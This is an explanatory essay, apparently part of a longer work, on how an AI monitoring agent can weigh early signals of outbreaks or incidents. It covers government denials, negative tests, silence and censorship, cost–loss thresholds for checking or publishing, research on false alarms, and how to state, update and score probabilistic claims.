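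A government's denial is stronger evidence when outsiders can check it. Suppose WHO believes there is a 70% chance of an outbreak, and that governments at first deny 60% of real outbreaks and 95% of false ones. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.63 and lowers the probability only to 60%. Now suppose the government also sends samples to a foreign laboratory, which would find nothing in 5% of real outbreaks and 95% of false ones. A negative result would, on its own, lower the original 70% to 11%.

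WHO asked Tanzania for this kind of check in January 2025. It had received reliable reports of suspected Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, on 10 January. It informed other governments on 13 January and the public the next day, describing nine suspected cases and eight deaths (WHO, 2025). Tanzania's health minister replied that everyone suspected of having the virus had tested negative by 15 January. WHO's head then asked the country to send its samples to international reference laboratories and collect more (ASCP, *No One In Tanzania Has Tested Positive For Marburg Virus, Government Says*, 2025). On 20 January the president announced a confirmed case at a joint press conference with WHO (MyJoyOnline).

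The minister may have described the earlier results accurately, since the positive sample could have come later. Most suspicions about individual patients were also wrong or unproven. When the president confirmed that one case, 25 other suspected cases had tested negative, and WHO (2025) reports that all 90 suspected cases from the following three weeks also tested negative. A claim of an outbreak could be true even though most suspected patients didn't have the disease.

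### When a test can't detect the event

Negative tests also misled people at the start of the 2026 Congolese Ebola outbreak, because the first tests could detect only the Zaire virus. The first negative field tests in the city of Bunia date to 30 April (Magome, 2026, *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say*). Local authorities assumed the illness wasn't Ebola (KAFE, *Congo reports sharp rise in Ebola cases*). Another 20 samples tested negative on the standard kit before the national laboratory in Kinshasa found the Bundibugyo virus (WHO, 2026).

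Suppose an investigator had given the illness a 40% chance of being Zaire, 10% of being Bundibugyo and 50% of being something else. If the negative tests rule out Zaire, the other two possibilities keep their 1-to-5 ratio, so the chance of Bundibugyo rises from 10% to about 17%. It rises because the tests removed a rival explanation and couldn't have detected Bundibugyo.

Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, describe four similar incidents in the region from March and April that nobody publicly resolved. In Burundi, 35 people fell ill and five died, and tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing. The other three were a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, a death with bleeding in Kasaï and three suspected cases in South Sudan. Bhadelia and colleagues don't claim that any of these belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak,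 and Kasaï is far from the rest. But a monitoring system needs a separate category for signals that nobody has confirmed or explained, because filing them under "negative" would treat open questions as settled.

### The case for speaking before confirmation

WHO told the public about the suspected Marburg outbreak four days after hearing of it and six days before the government confirmed it. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that WHO received the Ebola alert on 5 May but waited for confirmatory tests before announcing the outbreak on 15 May. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

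The alert WHO had on 5 May described an unknown illness with high mortality in the Mongbwalu area, where four health workers had died within four days. WHO couldn't have named the virus yet, but it could have published that description as an unconfirmed report without waiting for a laboratory. Limiting the first statement to what people already have good reason to believe removes much of the conflict between speaking early and speaking accurately.

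South Korea's experience suggests how much earlier such a statement could come. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* compares the 425 events that the country's disease agency found in 2023 with WHO's official listings. The agency recorded eight events an average of 20 days (median 17) before WHO listed them. The lead ranged from five days, for avian influenza in China, to 41 days, for dengue fever in Chad.

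The 20-day average lead measures the delay before official publication, which matters to a reader waiting for WHO to publish. It doesn't show that the agency discovered the outbreaks 20 days before WHO did. The agency was using WHO's own monitoring system, so WHO's analysts may have seen the same articles on the same day and spent the next weeks verifying them.

The eight events are only the successes. The agency first learned of another seven matching events from WHO's restricted site, and WHO listed five more that the agency had not classed as events. The evaluation doesn't report how many of the 425 events later proved mistaken, so we can't tell how often an early announcement would have been wrong. The agency cross-checked signals against official statements, embassy letters and other sources, then shared only 96 of the 425 events externally.

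### Wuhan in December 2019

COVID-19 is the best-known example of chatter supposedly giving an early warning. On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan reported 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause and linked them to a seafood and live animal market. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* (Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dates the first officially identified cases to around 8 December.

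The earliest claimed trace of the outbreak is in WeChat, China's most popular social media app. In *Using WeChat, a Chinese Social Media App, for Early Detection*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked how often people had used certain words in posts and searches. Use of "Feidian", the Chinese name for SARS, rose on 15 December, stayed fairly high for two weeks and jumped on 30 December. By 15 December, between five and 11 of the patients later confirmed by laboratory tests were already ill. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors who saw such cases thought of SARS and discussed it with colleagues.

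That is possible, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that WeChat could have revealed the outbreak two weeks early. Wang and colleagues knew what they were looking for, set no alert threshold and ran no statistical test. They also examined at least 14 words over the 44 days before the announcement, and a detector with a 2.5% false positive rate would issue about 15 false alerts in that many checks. "SARS" peaked on 1 December, "novel coronavirus" jumped on 11 December, and "diarrhea" rose too. "Feidian" stands out because its rise lasted. But the index covered all of WeChat and showed only a number, so nobody could read the posts behind it. Searches for the same words in Hubei, Wuhan's own province, did not rise until 30 December.

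Chatter was still hard to interpret on 30 December. *Public Engagement and Government Responsiveness in the Communications About COVID-19* describes a manual check of 469 posts from that day on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The posts contained phrases such as "Wuhan pneumonia", but the researchers discarded 466 of them as irrelevant.

People and programs that read news reports did better. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared three services. ProMED, a network of disease experts who share outbreak reports, circulated a Chinese online news item on 30 December, a day before the official notice from Wuhan. HealthMap and PADI-web, which are more automated, found one and three articles respectively on 31 December. Those four articles may have repeated the official notice, which came out the same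 day.

BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to track diseases, often gets credit for a longer lead. *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI* places its alert about a week before officials acknowledged a new coronavirus. *An Analysis of Body Language of Patients Using Artificial Intelligence* dates the alert to 31 December and WHO's announcement to 9 January, and describes much of the press coverage as exaggerated. The two accounts are consistent if the lead is measured against the identification of the virus. BlueDot had no lead over Wuhan's own notice of the outbreak.

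On 30 or 31 December, a careful system could have reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. It could not have established that the cause was a new coronavirus, which officials identified on 9 January, or that the virus spread between people, which they confirmed later that month. It also had no disease name to search for. PADI-web, which French researchers had built to monitor animal diseases, found 150 of its first 275 relevant articles by searching for symptoms. It found the other 125 by searching for named diseases, often because journalists had compared the new illness with bird flu. Valentin and colleagues suggest adding words like "mysterious" and "unknown" to such searches.

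### What makes a second source useful?

A second source is useful only if it could have contradicted the first and doesn't get its information from the same posts. In May 2026, a Ugandan laboratory found the Bundibugyo virus in a man who had travelled from the Congo. Because the laboratory ran its own test on its own patient, the result would have been good evidence even if every Congolese report had been wrong.

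If a source sometimes repeats chatter without checking it, its confirmations become much weaker evidence, but its denials can still be strong evidence. Suppose a local newspaper that checks every story itself confirms 80% of true stories and 5% of false ones, so its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 16. If it instead repeats the chatter without checking half the time, it will carry 90% of true stories and 52.5% of false ones, and the ratio falls to 1.7. A denial has a ratio of about 0.21 in both cases, because the newspaper denies a story only after checking it.

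An AI agent can often choose which source to ask. Suppose posts about a fire at a chemical plant have led it to a probability of 20%, and it can make one query. The error rates here are invented:

| Source | Reports a fire if there is one | Reports a fire if there isn't | Probability after a report | Probability after no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality sensor downwind | 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |
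| Fire brigade's incident feed | 70% | 1% | 95% | 7% |
| Local news site that quotes posts | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Plant's duty manager | 50% | 0.1% | 99% | 11% |

The news site is the most likely to mention a real fire but the least useful to check, because it would probably mention a false one too. The manager has reasons to hide a fire and hardly any to invent one, so an admission is nearly conclusive, while a denial is much weaker evidence. The sensor isn't influenced by online posts, but it can't distinguish a burning plant from a burning field next door. If both the sensor and the incident feed report a fire, and their errors are independent, the probability of a fire rises above 99%.

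When the agent asks a person about a possible fire, it should ask about something they can observe, such as "Can you see smoke from your window?" A resident with a clear view can answer no. If the agent asks "Have you heard about the fire?", people may just repeat the chatter. The agent should also ask how residents know what they report. It shouldn't contact fifty residents at once, since some of them would post that there was a fire, and the agent might later count those posts as evidence.

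### When is silence evidence?

Silence counts against an event only if the source would probably have spoken by now. For a source that almost never reports false events, the likelihood ratio of silence is roughly:

ratio = 1 − (share of real events it ever reports × share of those reports that would have arrived by now)

If the fire brigade's feed eventually lists 70% of real fires, and half of those entries appear within ten minutes, silence at ten minutes has a likelihood ratio of 0.65. The ratio falls to 0.30, the figure used in the table, only after every entry has had time to appear. An agent that checks too early and records "not confirmed by the fire brigade" may mistake an ordinary delay for evidence against the fire.

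The Korean evaluation shows that official silence can be weak evidence against an event. Of its 425 events, the agency learned about seven from WHO. WHO listed only eight of the other 418, all of them late. Two of those eight had appeared within a week, and six within 20 days. If all 418 were real, WHO's silence would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, however long it lasted. That somewhat understates the value of silence, because the 425 include repeated updates about the same outbreaks, but a missing WHO notice is still little reason to doubt a report of dengue fever.

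The absence of a spike can be equally uninformative. WHO AFRO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) found that online conversation about the Ebola outbreak peaked when officials announced it on 15 May, three weeks after the first known suspected case died. A detector that relied on that peak would have missed the outbreak until the announcement, and the lack of a peak in early May was not evidence that the people of Mongbwalu were well.

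Censorship makes silence harder to interpret, because posts about a real event can disappear. A monitoring system can sometimes detect these removals. *Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China* uses data from the Weiboscope project, which rereads selected Weibo accounts every 15 to 20 minutes. If a post has vanished, the project's software requests it again, and a "permission denied" error shows that a censor removed it. An agent that finds many such errors should stop treating the remaining silence as evidence against the event. But the removals don't prove that the event happened, since censors also delete false rumours. If censors removed posts for 80% of real outbreaks and 60% of falsely rumoured ones, a wave of removals would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

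## How much evidence should each kind of action require?

How much evidence an AI agent needs depends on what it is about to do. In the earlier example, an agent estimated from online posts that there was a 20% chance of a fire at a chemical plant. That is enough reason to check the fire brigade's feed, but the agent would need much more evidence before announcing a fire. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding how much evidence an action requires.

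### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a road manager can salt the roads at a cost of C. If the roads freeze without salt, accidents cause a loss of L. Salting costs C whatever the weather does. Not salting costs nothing on a mild night and L on a freezing one, so if the probability of a freeze is p, it costs p × L on average. Salting is cheaper when p × L is more than C, which gives the rule:

act when p > C / L

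*Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre, uses this model to explain how probability forecasts can guide yes/no decisions. L must be the loss that acting prevents, which may be much less than the total damage. If salt prevents only half the accidents, the threshold doubles.

The same reasoning applies to checking an alert. If a check costs 1 and prevents a loss of 200 when the event is real, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a real event is above 1/200, or 0.5%. The alert for a very rare event in the earlier example had a 1% chance of being real, so even that alert is worth checking.

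Publishing a claim is different because most of its cost arises only when the claim is wrong. Suppose publishing early gains 10 if the event is real and costs 50 if it isn't. The average result is 10p − 50(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 50/60, or 83%. One formula covers both cases:

threshold = cost if there is no event ÷ (cost if there is no event + net gain if there is)

For the check, the net gain is 199, because the system still pays 1 for checking.

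A single alert can be a good reason to investigate without being a good reason to tell anyone that something has happened. An alert from the hypothetical fire detector had a 27% chance of being real. Checking it means a loss of 1 and an average saving of 54, while publishing it would mean an average loss of about 34. Under the same assumptions, a 3.0% chance of being real is enough to justify checking one of ECDC's alerts, but a 75% chance is not enough to justify publishing one of its signals.

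Checking alerts that have only a 0.5% chance of being real can be the right policy, even though about 199 in 200 of those checks will find nothing.

### A ladder of actions

Research on the value of weather forecasts mostly uses this single choice between acting and not acting, as *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker’s Perspective* (2025) notes. A monitoring system usually has several actions available. These invented figures are for the chemical plant:

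| Action | Cost if there is no fire | Net gain if there is | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the alert | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Gather more evidence | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Tell a supervisor | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Tell the public | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Shut the plant down | 900 | 100 | 90% |

At a probability of 20%, the agent should record the alert, look for more evidence and tell a supervisor. A matching story on a news site that quotes posts would raise the probability only to 25%, which would not change what the agent should do. A reading from the air-quality sensor would raise it to 88%, enough to tell the public but not to shut the plant. An entry in the fire brigade's feed would raise it to 95%, enough to do both.

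A physical action can require far less evidence than a public statement if it does little harm and is easy to undo, such as holding a delivery lorry at the gate for five minutes. If holding the lorry does 1 unit of harm when there is no fire and 99 units of good when there is, the threshold for holding it is a 1% probability of fire.

The threshold for telling the public also depends on what people can do with the information. The gain of 10 assumes that readers only find out sooner. If the smoke is toxic and people nearby could close their windows, the gain might be 500, and the threshold would fall to 9%. Tornado forecasters work with similar stakes, and about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a survey study of the southeastern United States.

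Reversible actions require less evidence because mistakes do less harm. If a prompt correction could undo 40 of the 50 points of harm from a false report, publishing would be worthwhile when the event was more than 50% likely to be real. Corrections rarely work that well. The AP announced within five minutes of the false White House story that its account had been hacked, but the announcement couldn't reverse any share sales made in the meantime.

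It also matters who the error harms. A platform that publishes a false accusation may lose a little credibility, while the accused person suffers most of the harm. If the platform counts only 2 of the 50 points of harm, its threshold drops from 83% to 17%. This can happen without anyone being reckless if the platform measures clicks and complaints but not the harm to a stranger.

Finally, the system can often wait. Suppose the agent is at 88%, and the fire brigade will settle the question in ten minutes. Publishing now gains 2.8 on average. If the delay would cost 2 of the 10 points of gain, waiting gains 0.88 × 8, or about 7.0. Waiting is better even though 88% is above the threshold. If d is the part of the gain that a delay would destroy, publishing at once beats waiting only when:

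p > 50 / (50 + d)

With d = 2, the threshold is 96%. An earthquake warning is nearly useless after a minute, so d might be 9, which lowers the threshold to 85%. A system that can get a quick, reliable answer should therefore require more certainty before it reports an event without one.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

An estimate of the harm from a false public warning should include its effect on how people respond to later ones. If people stop listening, a false alarm today could lead to deaths next year. The evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed.

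The psychologist Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms in a series of laboratory experiments, which he described in a 1984 book. He told volunteers that they would receive an intense electric shock at a known time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, he measured their heart rate and skin conductivity. The false alarm reduced their fear, especially if the first threat had seemed very likely or the second closely resembled it. Explaining why he had cancelled the shock did not restore the threat's credibility.

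A person can feel less afraid of a flood warning and still leave the house. Breznitz also gave volunteers a chance to protect themselves during three minutes of staged warnings. Most of those who took it did so as soon as the first stage began. If people behave like this outside the laboratory, the first announcement matters most, because many may have made up their minds before a better-supported one arrives.

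The best-known evidence linking false alarms to deaths comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill between 12% and 29% more people and injure between 14% and 32% more, with other measured factors held constant. The ranges reflect different definitions of the area and period used to calculate the share.

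These effects are large and appeared under every definition that Simmons and Sutter tried. But the study had no data on whether anybody had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in ways that a regression does not capture, such as how easily residents can reach solid shelter.

Survey findings conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* drew on four surveys with 4,162 participants and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action. It concluded that worries about a complacent public may be overblown. Earlier survey research had found that the county's actual rate did predict residents' responses, but not their beliefs about the rate. Hurricane research is more reassuring. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites an analysis in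 which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again.

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of comparing different places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide on 60 simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the cost–loss threshold was 20%. A computer advised salting whenever the probability of a freeze reached a certain level, which varied between groups. The results for the 354 students in the analysis, 31 of whom received no advice and are left out of this table, were:

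| Advised salting at | Advice that proved false | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

The students trusted the computer more when it gave fewer false alarms, but their decisions were clearly worse only in the group with the most false alarms. They trusted the computer that missed 11 of the 18 freezes slightly more than the one that missed two. Trust is therefore a poor measure of how well a warning system works.

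Half of the groups that received advice also saw the probability of a freeze. With the correct 20% threshold, seeing the probability lowered the average cost from $1,050 to $991, about 45% of the way to the $920 that perfect use of the advice would have cost. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the probability made no significant difference to cost, trust or compliance.

Students in the experiment risked only a small prize, and false alarms ranged from 53% to 68%, so it doesn't show what happens when 97% of alerts are false. Showing people probabilities didn't always help either. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw a freeze probability of about 17% to 23% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. People can take a low probability as a reason to do nothing, so a warning that includes one should also include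 a recommended action.

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, put lost trust into the cost–loss rule. If a share q of people obey a warning, the average cost when one goes out is:

qC + (1 − q)pL

If q is constant, the best threshold is still C / L. Suppose instead that the share of people who obey equals the share of warnings that prove true, and that every forecast probability is equally common. With C / L at 20%, the best threshold then rises to 41%. Compliance rises from 60% to 71%, and the warnings save about 9% more in total. If trust depends this strongly on accuracy, fewer warnings can protect people better. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest a weaker dependence.

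Explaining a false alarm may also limit the damage. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) distinguishes single from repeated false alarms and advises that people usually respond as before if they understand why an alarm was false. This conflicts with Breznitz's result, perhaps because his volunteers had only the word of the person who had just misled them. Mackie's doctoral research on Australian bushfires also complicates the idea that each false alarm wears people down. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports that warning fatigue reduced people's attention, but that the fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell.

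False alarms do seem dangerous when they keep happening and the problem isn't fixed. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, a dam's evacuation siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. "I just don't trust it anymore," one resident told Nautilus. She said that at the next alarm she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. If the dam had failed, that delay could use up all the time she had to evacuate.

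### Sensitive alarms and overloaded staff

People who monitor outbreaks disagree about how many false alerts to accept. Some want sensitive alarms because a missed outbreak can become a catastrophe, while a false alert wastes an hour. Others reply that staff who receive too many alerts will miss outbreaks too. *The practice of event-based surveillance* (2021) accepts both arguments. It calls sensitive early warning imperative, but also describes a pilot project that asked for reports of anyone with three abundant liquid stools in a day, to try to catch a single case of cholera. One district produced 1,500 signals in a year, none of which was cholera.

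Whether the definition was too broad, as the review concludes, depends on the loss from a missed case. After 1,500 signals without cholera, the true share of signals that indicate cholera is probably below 0.2%. If catching a case early prevents a loss 200 times the cost of a check, checking is worthwhile only when that share is above 0.5%, so these checks probably weren't worthwhile. If the loss is 2,000 times the cost, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and 1,500 checks that found no cholera are too few to show that the definition was a mistake.

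This calculation favours sensitive alarms whenever the possible loss is huge, but it holds only if somebody is free to make each check. Suppose a team can check 40 alerts a day. With a strict setting, the detector sends 40 alerts a day, four of them real, and the team finds all four. With a sensitive setting, it sends 400, six of them real. If the team picks 40 of these at random, it finds an average of 0.6 real events a day, compared with four under the strict setting.

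If the team can rank the alerts by probability, however, it can check the top 40 and should do at least as well as with the strict setting. Overload causes misses mainly when staff can't tell good alerts from bad ones without opening them, and much of the dispute is about how often that is the case. The fact that an outbreak would be catastrophic doesn't help the team choose which alerts to check, because it is equally true of all 400.

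Limited time also raises the threshold for a check. Suppose the least promising alert the team has time to check has a 2% chance of being real, and checking it would save 4 on average. Checking a different alert means dropping this one, so the other alert is worth checking only if doing so would save at least 4 on average, instead of 1. This raises the threshold from 0.5% to 2%.

Raising or lowering the evidence threshold may not help, as research on tornado warnings shows. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Better forecasts would help because they reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes.

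How staff treat alarms depends heavily on whether they can check them. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 256 people in four experiments run a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. Participants in the first experiment could not check alarms, and when only 10% of alarms were real, they eventually responded to about 16% of all alarms. This cry-wolf effect was sensible because a right answer earned as many points as a wrong one lost, so responding was worthwhile only if an alarm was more than 50% likely to be real.

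In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm in about eight seconds, and they now rarely ignored one. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, they checked almost every one and made the correct decision 98% of the time. But checking took time from their other tasks. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, participants completed 19% fewer of those tasks than similar groups had in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time each check took changed little, but a heavier workload did affect the result.

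### When software makes the first check

An AI system can do the first check at very little cost by reading each alert and consulting a few sources. If each check costs 0.01 and catching a real event prevents a loss of 200, the threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. The team with 400 alerts a day could then use the sensitive setting. If the AI passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, the staff receive about 25 alerts a day, which is within their limit of 40. Of these, 5.4 are real, compared with the four the team found using the strict setting.

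The advantage depends on the AI's own sensitivity. If it passes on fewer than two-thirds of the real alerts, the team finds fewer than four and would do better with the strict setting and no AI. The staff might not notice, because their shorter list would look better than before. They should use some of the 15 daily checks they no longer need to review a random sample of the alerts the AI discarded.

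An easy first check doesn't change the 83% threshold for publishing, because a false claim would still do as much harm. A check that is easy for the agent's owner may also burden other people. If an agent phones a plant's duty manager about every alert, it takes up the manager's time. A manager who gets thirty calls a day about fires that don't exist will probably stop answering, and the agent will lose one of its best sources.

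## How should a system state its uncertainty, and how can it be checked?

Thresholds for action are useful only if the system's probabilities are accurate and recipients understand them. A claim about an event therefore has to be clear enough to act on and specific enough to check later.

Suppose the agent watching the chemical plant finds a spike in posts about smoke and estimates a 20% chance of a fire, which is enough to tell a supervisor. A bad message might read:

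> Fire at Eastfield chemical plant. Dozens of residents report an explosion and emergency services are responding. High confidence.

A better one would be:

> Between 14:05 and 14:15 today, 46 public posts mentioned smoke or fire at the Eastfield chemical plant, compared with the usual two. They come from three apparently independent sources. There is about a 20% chance that a fire started at the plant between 13:45 and 14:15. The most likely alternative is stubble burning in the next field. It is too early to expect an entry in the fire brigade's incident feed. An entry would raise the estimate to about 95%, and no entry by 15:00 would lower it to about 7%.

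In the bad message, 46 posts become dozens of residents, and there is an emergency response that nobody mentioned. The better message separates the count, which anyone can check, from the agent's conclusion. It includes a place and a period because a prediction with no time limit, such as "there will be a fire at Eastfield", would come true eventually. The supervisor learns from the rival explanation to check which side of the fence the smoke is on, and from the last sentence how long to wait for better evidence.

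A phone notification could shorten this to "Unconfirmed: about a 20% chance of a fire at the Eastfield plant" and show the rest when tapped. If the agent adds a detail, the probability has to fall. For example, if a quarter of such fires injure somebody, the chance of a fire with injuries is 5%.

Much of this format follows *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, a directive on intelligence reports from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments, describe the quality of their sources, and assess plausible alternatives. Where appropriate, they should also identify what would change their conclusions.

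### Words or numbers?

ICD 203 also fixes the meaning of seven expressions of probability, each with a synonym:

| Term | Synonym | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
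| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges are too coarse for many alerts. The probability of the Eastfield fire falls exactly on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The 83% threshold for telling the public lies inside "very likely", so a reader who sees only that phrase can't tell whether a claim meets the threshold. The scale also doesn't go below 1%, although a 0.5% chance of a fire was enough to justify a check.

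The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and nobody expects to learn anything before the toss that would change that. An estimated 50% chance of a fire, based on three posts, could rise to 95% ten minutes later. But National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies had struggled to apply the rule because the directive never defined its confidence levels. An AI system can avoid this problem by stating how far the next piece of evidence would move its estimate, as the better Eastfield message does.

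Readers often don't share the official meanings of phrases like "very unlikely". In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed eight sentences from real intelligence reports to 924 people, just over half of them Australian. The participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant. The researchers then divided the overlap between each answer and the official range by the total span of the two. For "very unlikely", an answer of 1–15% overlaps the official 5–20% by 10 points out of a total span of 19, which gives 53%.

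Average agreement was 32% with words alone and 66% when the range was printed in brackets after the phrase. The other two formats, a link to the full table and a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help substantially. Some improvement was inevitable in the bracket group because they could see the right answer, so it is more surprising that their agreement was still only 66%. To tell readers its probability, a system should print the number where they will see it.

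In a larger experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers, with or without words, worked better than words alone. However, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey a probability more clearly than a recommendation. "A fire is unlikely" sounds like advice to carry on working, whereas "There is a 20% chance of a fire" leaves the supervisor to decide what to do, so a message that gives a number should add a recommendation such as "look at the east fence now".

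In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions of uncertainty. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If one agent writes that a fire is "possible" and a second agent converts the word back into a number, the probability can rise with no new evidence.

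A model may define "likely" much as people do and still apply it to answers that are usually wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty and used them to score the expressions that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 attached to their own answers. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but GPT-4o's scores did worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems.

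*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise figure too much, even when a system is well calibrated overall. If an estimate comes from three posts, "about 20%" is better than "19.7%". "About 1 in 500" is also easier to grasp than "0.2%".

### Updates and retractions

If the fire brigade's feed still has no entry at 15:00, the agent should send an update: "The chance of a fire is now about 7%, down from 20% at 14:16, because most real fires would be in the fire brigade's feed by now." Without the old figure, a supervisor who missed the first message can't tell whether a fire has become more or less likely. ODNI also expects analysts to explain how a judgment differs from their earlier ones and what led to the change.

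When an agent estimates a 20% chance of fire, there should be no fire four times out of five, so the absence of one doesn't by itself make the estimate a mistake. The agent only needs to announce the outcome. It should retract a claim if the evidence never supported it, perhaps because the agent misread a joke or counted copies as witnesses. Suppose two of the three Eastfield sources, each of which had tripled the odds of a fire, turn out to be copies of the third. Removing them lowers the estimate from 20% to about 3%. The agent should withdraw the old figure and give the new one, but it shouldn't announce that there is no fire, because it still has one source that it can't explain.

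The retraction should reach everyone who received the original and identify the part that was wrong. The original should stay in place with a prominent correction, because copies would still circulate if it were deleted, and their readers would find nothing at the source to contradict them. It should also have a permanent identifier, so that other programs that repeated the claim can find the correction and withdraw their own versions. Keeping the original also preserves the record needed to score the system.

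### Scoring a set of claims

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score. For each claim, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a claim made at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it proves true and 0.81 if it proves false, while a claim made at 50% scores 0.25 either way.

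A reliability table shows where a system goes wrong. It groups claims by their stated probability and compares that with the share that proved true. These are 20 invented claims, six of them true:

| Stated probability | Claims | True | Share true | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 2.46 |
| All | 20 | 6 | 30% | 4.36 |

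The Brier score is 4.36 ÷ 20, or 0.218. The system is well calibrated at 10% and 50% but badly overconfident at 90%. Six claims is a small sample, but if the true rate were 90%, three or fewer would prove true less than 2% of the time. The result at 50% is much weaker evidence of good calibration, because two out of four would be quite common even if the true rate were 25%.

Researchers often summarize such a table with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of claims. Here the only gap is 0.40, for the six claims stated at 90%, so the ECE is 6/20 × 0.40 = 0.12.

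Suppose another system reports a 30% probability for every alert because 30% of alerts are real. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and its Brier score of 0.210 is slightly better than the overconfident system's. But it can't help a team with time to check only six of the 20 alerts decide which ones to check, because it ranks them all equally. Six alerts chosen at random would include 1.8 real events on average, while the overconfident system's top six include three.

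The Brier score can be split into parts that show this:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a system would get by always stating the base rate of 30%, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated and observed rates, here 0.048. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's observed rate and the base rate, here 0.040. The first system's score is therefore 0.210 + 0.048 − 0.040 = 0.218. Its forecasts contain information about which alerts to check, but its overconfidence worsens the score more than that information improves it. If it stated 50% instead of 90%, its score would improve to 0.170 without any better evidence.

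*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that training a language model to forecast disruptions from news cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.174 to 0.053. The paper also notes that its comparison forecast, a constant historical rate, could not distinguish one case from another.

The Brier score can mislead when events are very rare. If an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, a system that always reports a probability of zero scores 0.001, which looks nearly perfect, and one that always reports the base rate scores 0.000999. It is therefore essential to compare any system's score with the base rate's score and to count missed events separately.

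### Why small errors matter for rare events

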